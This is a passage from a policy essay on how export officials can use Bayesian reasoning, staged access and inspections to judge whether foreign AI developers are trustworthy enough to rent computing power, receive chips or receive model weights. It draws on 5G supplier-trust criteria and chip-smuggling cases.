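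The calculation so far assumes that the three checks are independent. Suppose the auditors copy the list of chips from the census. A developer that fooled the census with false records can then fool the auditors with the same records. Perhaps 75% of untrustworthy developers that passed the census would also pass this audit, compared with 30% for an independent audit. The audit's ratio falls from 3 to 0.90/0.75, or 1.2.

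The non-allied firm then reaches only about 88.6%, below the ally that nobody inspected, even though it has passed three checks. The inspected ally drops to 98.6% and no longer qualifies to receive model weights. An official who didn't know how the auditors worked would have approved both transfers.

Lawyers call this mistake dependence neglect. *Combatting Bayesian Criticism* (Hampson, 2026) gives the example of two witnesses who have talked to each other. It also describes the case of Sally Clark, who was convicted of murdering her two babies after an expert witness treated two cot deaths in one family as unrelated events. In fact, a family that has suffered one cot death is more likely to suffer another. The conviction was later overturned.

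Evidence in an export file is easy to count twice. IAPS points out that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are in a data centre only if they have a record of which chips should be there. If the buyer supplied that record, the paperwork and the visit are close to being one piece of evidence. Inspectors can avoid this by getting serial numbers from the manufacturer. Auditors can choose their own sample, and an official can ask whether a host government based its assurance on its own inspection or on the company's security plan.

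Hampson also describes the opposite error, which is underestimating the combined weight of several modest but independent pieces of evidence. The certificate alone would take the non-allied firm to about 58%, the audit alone to 75%, and the census alone to about 83%. An official who rejected each as insufficient would miss that together they pass her threshold for chips.

### Access in stages

A new developer can't pass a chip census before it has any chips, so an official who insists on all the evidence at once will exclude every newcomer. She can avoid this by starting with the transfer that is easiest to stop, which is renting out computing power. If the loss from a bad rental is only three times the benefit of a good one (another invented figure), the threshold for renting is 75%. The non-allied firm could reach about 80% with a certificate and a deep audit. It could then rent while the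 operator watches how it behaves, and later receive a small batch of chips for inspectors to count.

rebuilding.tech proposes something similar for countries that Washington trusts less. A company there could import the equivalent of 200 H100s a year under a licence exception, down from 1,700 in the tier rule of January 2025. It could still import up to about 1,700 if the additional chips had a "High Security" certification. This ties access to a property of the hardware, which may be easier to check than the intentions of the buyer.

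One possible arrangement for all three kinds of transfer looks like this. The periods are only illustrations.

| Stage | Evidence before access | When it expires | Grounds for withdrawal | What withdrawal achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented computing | Checks on owners and users; an audit | After three months | Undeclared owner or user; work that doesn't fit the declared purpose | Stops use the same day |
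| Chips | A census of earlier chips; a deep audit; consent to surprise visits | After a year | Refusal of a visit; missing chips; a false report | Stops further deliveries |
| Model weights | An attack test; a deep audit; security as good as the supplier's | Before each new model | An unreported theft; a failed attack test; removal of agreed safeguards | Stops access to later models |

The evidence has to expire because companies change. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a new owner or government makes the old evidence worthless, returning the official to her starting estimate. A year after the checks, her estimate would be just under 99% for the allied firm from the example and about 92.8% for the non-allied firm. Both would have lost access they had qualified for. IAPS proposes using inspectors' reports in licence renewals, which would give the Bureau of Industry and Security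 a regular occasion to reassess firms.

A company that plans to cheat can also exploit staged deliveries by behaving perfectly with 200 chips in order to get 50,000. The official can discourage this by increasing deliveries gradually, so that a company usually has more to gain from the next delivery than from selling the previous one.

Developers need to know in advance what would make them lose access. When the US government cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June 2026, it published no criteria. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality in time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the Commerce Department exempted certain "trusted partners" for one of the models, but there was no published standard for becoming one.

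Clear grounds can also worry people. In March 2026, an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai considered what would happen if Washington made location tracking a condition of a licence exemption. A European or Asian research institute could lose its exemption if its chips were moved from their approved location or put to an unapproved use, and the US government could see where its servers were. That is a real loss of privacy, but the institute would at least know which rule it had to follow. To be fair to the institute, the US government should suspend access on suspicion only for a fixed period, and should have to show evidence before making the suspension permanent.

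### Published criteria for trusted suppliers

Governments wrote down criteria for trusting foreign technology companies during the dispute over Huawei and 5G phone networks. Chip licences involve judging a buyer rather than a supplier, but in both cases an official has to assess a company in another country. Kleinhans (2019), in *Whom to trust in a 5G world*, expected the same arguments to arise over AI and urged Europe to settle its non-technical criteria while it had the chance.

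Officials from about 30 EU and NATO countries, and others including Japan and Australia, met at the Prague 5G Security Conference in May 2019. The conference's *The Prague Proposals* (2019) asks governments to consider the risk that another country could influence a supplier, including that country's "model of governance" and whether it has signed security or data protection agreements. It also calls for transparent ownership and regular tests for weaknesses, but sets no scores or pass mark. BusinessLIVE's *Security officials agree on plans for 5G* (2019) reports that the text was non-binding and named no supplier. In the White House's *U.S.-Poland Joint Declaration on 5G*, the United States and Poland endorsed the proposals and called for a careful evaluation of every supplier.

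The next attempt was more detailed. At the State Department's request, the Washington think tank CSIS assembled 25 experts, who published *Criteria for Security and Trust in Telecommunications Networks and Services* in 2020. It lists ten political criteria, seven about business practices and ten about cybersecurity. Seven of the political criteria depend on the country where the supplier is based, such as whether that country holds real elections, has independent courts or is a security partner of the buyer. Under the business criteria, state ownership is a bad sign, which would count against Humain, the state-owned Saudi company that received a large American chip licence in 2025.

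Independent tests come last in the CSIS criteria. They matter when a supplier has failed the other criteria and a government wants to use some of its equipment anyway, and even then they only "partially" reduce the risk. So a supplier whose home country fails the criteria can't earn full trust by passing inspections. This makes sense if the worry is that the supplier's government will order it to spy, because no inspection can rule out a future order. It makes less sense if the worry is careless security, because a good test is much better evidence of that than where the supplier is based.

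An article defending Huawei, published by NDU Press (2020), calls it "misguided" to judge a supplier's trustworthiness by where it has its headquarters. This conclusion serves Huawei's interests, but the reasoning is partly right. The official should base an initial estimate of trustworthiness on the headquarters location, then revise it using evidence about the company.

The AI proposals of 2025 and 2026 emphasize checking more, though most still start with nationality or membership. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would promise not to use their best chips for excessively risky training runs and would restrict non-members' access to them. Unlike signing the Pax Silica declaration, membership would involve something that can be verified, because the United States and its allies could keep a registry tracking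 each advanced chip from the factory until its destruction.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead proposes classifying individual buyers and giving each a quota. A council under the G7, the OECD or the UN would define the classes, and national agencies would issue the licences. This is closer to judging companies on their own evidence, but the proposal leaves the council to decide what puts a buyer in a higher class, which is the hard part.

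The U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act*, still a bill in early December 2026, would exempt a "trusted United States person" from some chip licences. According to PolicyRisk, the company would have to keep ownership and control of the chips, know its customers, meet physical and cybersecurity rules, and undergo an annual audit. Entities tied to countries of concern could own no more than 10% of it. These are good criteria for judging any data centre operator, but at first only American companies could qualify. An operator in Brazil with the same records would have to apply for a licence, though the government might later consider a limited extension of the exemption to allied countries.

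### If the numbers are guesses

Nobody has measured how often a dishonest developer would pass a chip census. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) notes the same problem in arms control, where past data for modelling inspections is hard to find. Critics of using probability in court ask where the numbers come from, and an official's colleagues may reasonably ask her the same question.

But an official who signs a licence without numbers has also judged that the developer is probably trustworthy enough. If she writes her estimates down, someone else can say which one is wrong. She can also vary each estimate and see whether the decision changes. The non-allied firm's 95.1% is close to the threshold. If the firm starts at 40% instead of 50%, it ends at 92.8% and doesn't qualify for chips. If only 10% of untrustworthy firms can pass the census, it ends at 97.5% and qualifies easily.

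Some guesses matter far more than others. *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (2013) reports that large changes in the inputs sometimes barely affect a likelihood ratio, while tiny ones can change it drastically. If 68% of untrustworthy firms can get a certificate instead of 70%, the ratio rises only from 1.36 to 1.40. But if 1% of untrustworthy firms can pass a very strict test instead of 3%, the ratio rises from about 32 to 95. Governments could estimate these small percentages by hiring people to stage a fake data centre and seeing how often their own inspectors noticed it was fake.

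An official who still distrusts the arithmetic can use the reasoning without it. Hampson has turned that reasoning into a checklist for judges, which asks them to consider how likely each piece of evidence would be if the accusation were false, and whether any pieces depend on one another. Researchers haven't yet tested whether the checklist improves judges' decisions, but asking those two questions would have exposed the mistake about the shared chip list.

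### Companies that prepare, and companies that change

Companies prepare for inspections, sometimes elaborately. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants filled a site with dummy servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, to replace machines that had already gone to China. According to IAPS's account of the indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. If such tricks let half of all untrustworthy firms pass the census in the invented example, the census's ratio would fall from 4.75 to 1.9, and the non-allied firm would again end at about 88.6%.

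The best response is to make this preparation harder. IAPS recommends that the company name its representatives before the visit, and that inspectors check their credentials on arrival, look for stickers that have been tampered with and make sure the machines work. A more unusual idea is to pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A smuggler would struggle to get a chip back from Shenzhen in time. The disruption should be modest, because data centres already replace faulty chips; the rate at one American supercomputing centre is about 0.45% a year. The scheme would need a register of who owns which chip, and embassy staff who could recognise a fake.

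Intentions can also change. Expiry dates largely answer this objection for rented servers and future chip deliveries, because the official gets to decide again, but she can't revisit a decision to share weights. With the invented 5% yearly risk of change, the allied firm that was 99.4% trustworthy when it received the weights would be at about 97.3% five years later. Before sharing, she should estimate how long the model will remain dangerous and whether the developer is likely to stay trustworthy that long. A model that others will have overtaken within a year is a better candidate for sharing than one that could help design a weapon for decades.

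### Who pays, and who is left out

Thorough inspection takes time and money that export officials don't have. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for the Bureau in fiscal year 2027, but IAPS thinks even this wouldn't be enough. It suggests using accredited private auditors, though the Bureau has no system for accrediting them yet. It also suggests video inspections as a middle step between signal timing and visits by officers. IAPS estimates that a worldwide network of timing servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and that developing the chips' software would cost less than $1 million.

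Officials can also use the likelihood ratio to save time. They can stop demanding documents that nearly every applicant can produce and focus on the few checks that dishonest applicants often fail. Deep audits will still be slow, so a developer that meets the lower threshold should be able to rent computing power while it waits for one.

The cost of providing evidence falls hardest on small companies and on countries outside the main alliances. They start out less trusted, so they need more evidence, and they have less money to pay for it. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that most of these countries can't realistically build their own frontier models, since the United States and China control about 90% of the relevant computing power. They compare the situation to satellite navigation, where European governments built Galileo because they could never be sure that the United States, though an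 ally, wouldn't cut off GPS.

Inspection can help such countries, provided that supplying governments give weight to a passed inspection. In the worked example, it is the only way the non-allied firm can get chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that many chip users in countries under suspicion would welcome a way to prove they are keeping to their licences. Supplying governments could pay for a first audit, ask less of buyers with small orders, and accept one another's inspections so that a company in Nairobi doesn't pay for the same audit three times.

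Some developers will remain shut out even if they pass every check. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Lawfare, argues that no policy of selling AI chips to China can be permissive, practical, enforceable and safe all at once, and would ban the sales altogether. An official can use the arithmetic to justify a refusal without settling that argument. If she thinks a developer has only a 5% chance of being trustworthy, passing all three checks in the example would raise it to about 50%, far below the threshold for chips. If her main fear is an order from the developer's government, even 50% is too high, because the checks would barely change her estimate of whether the company could refuse the order.
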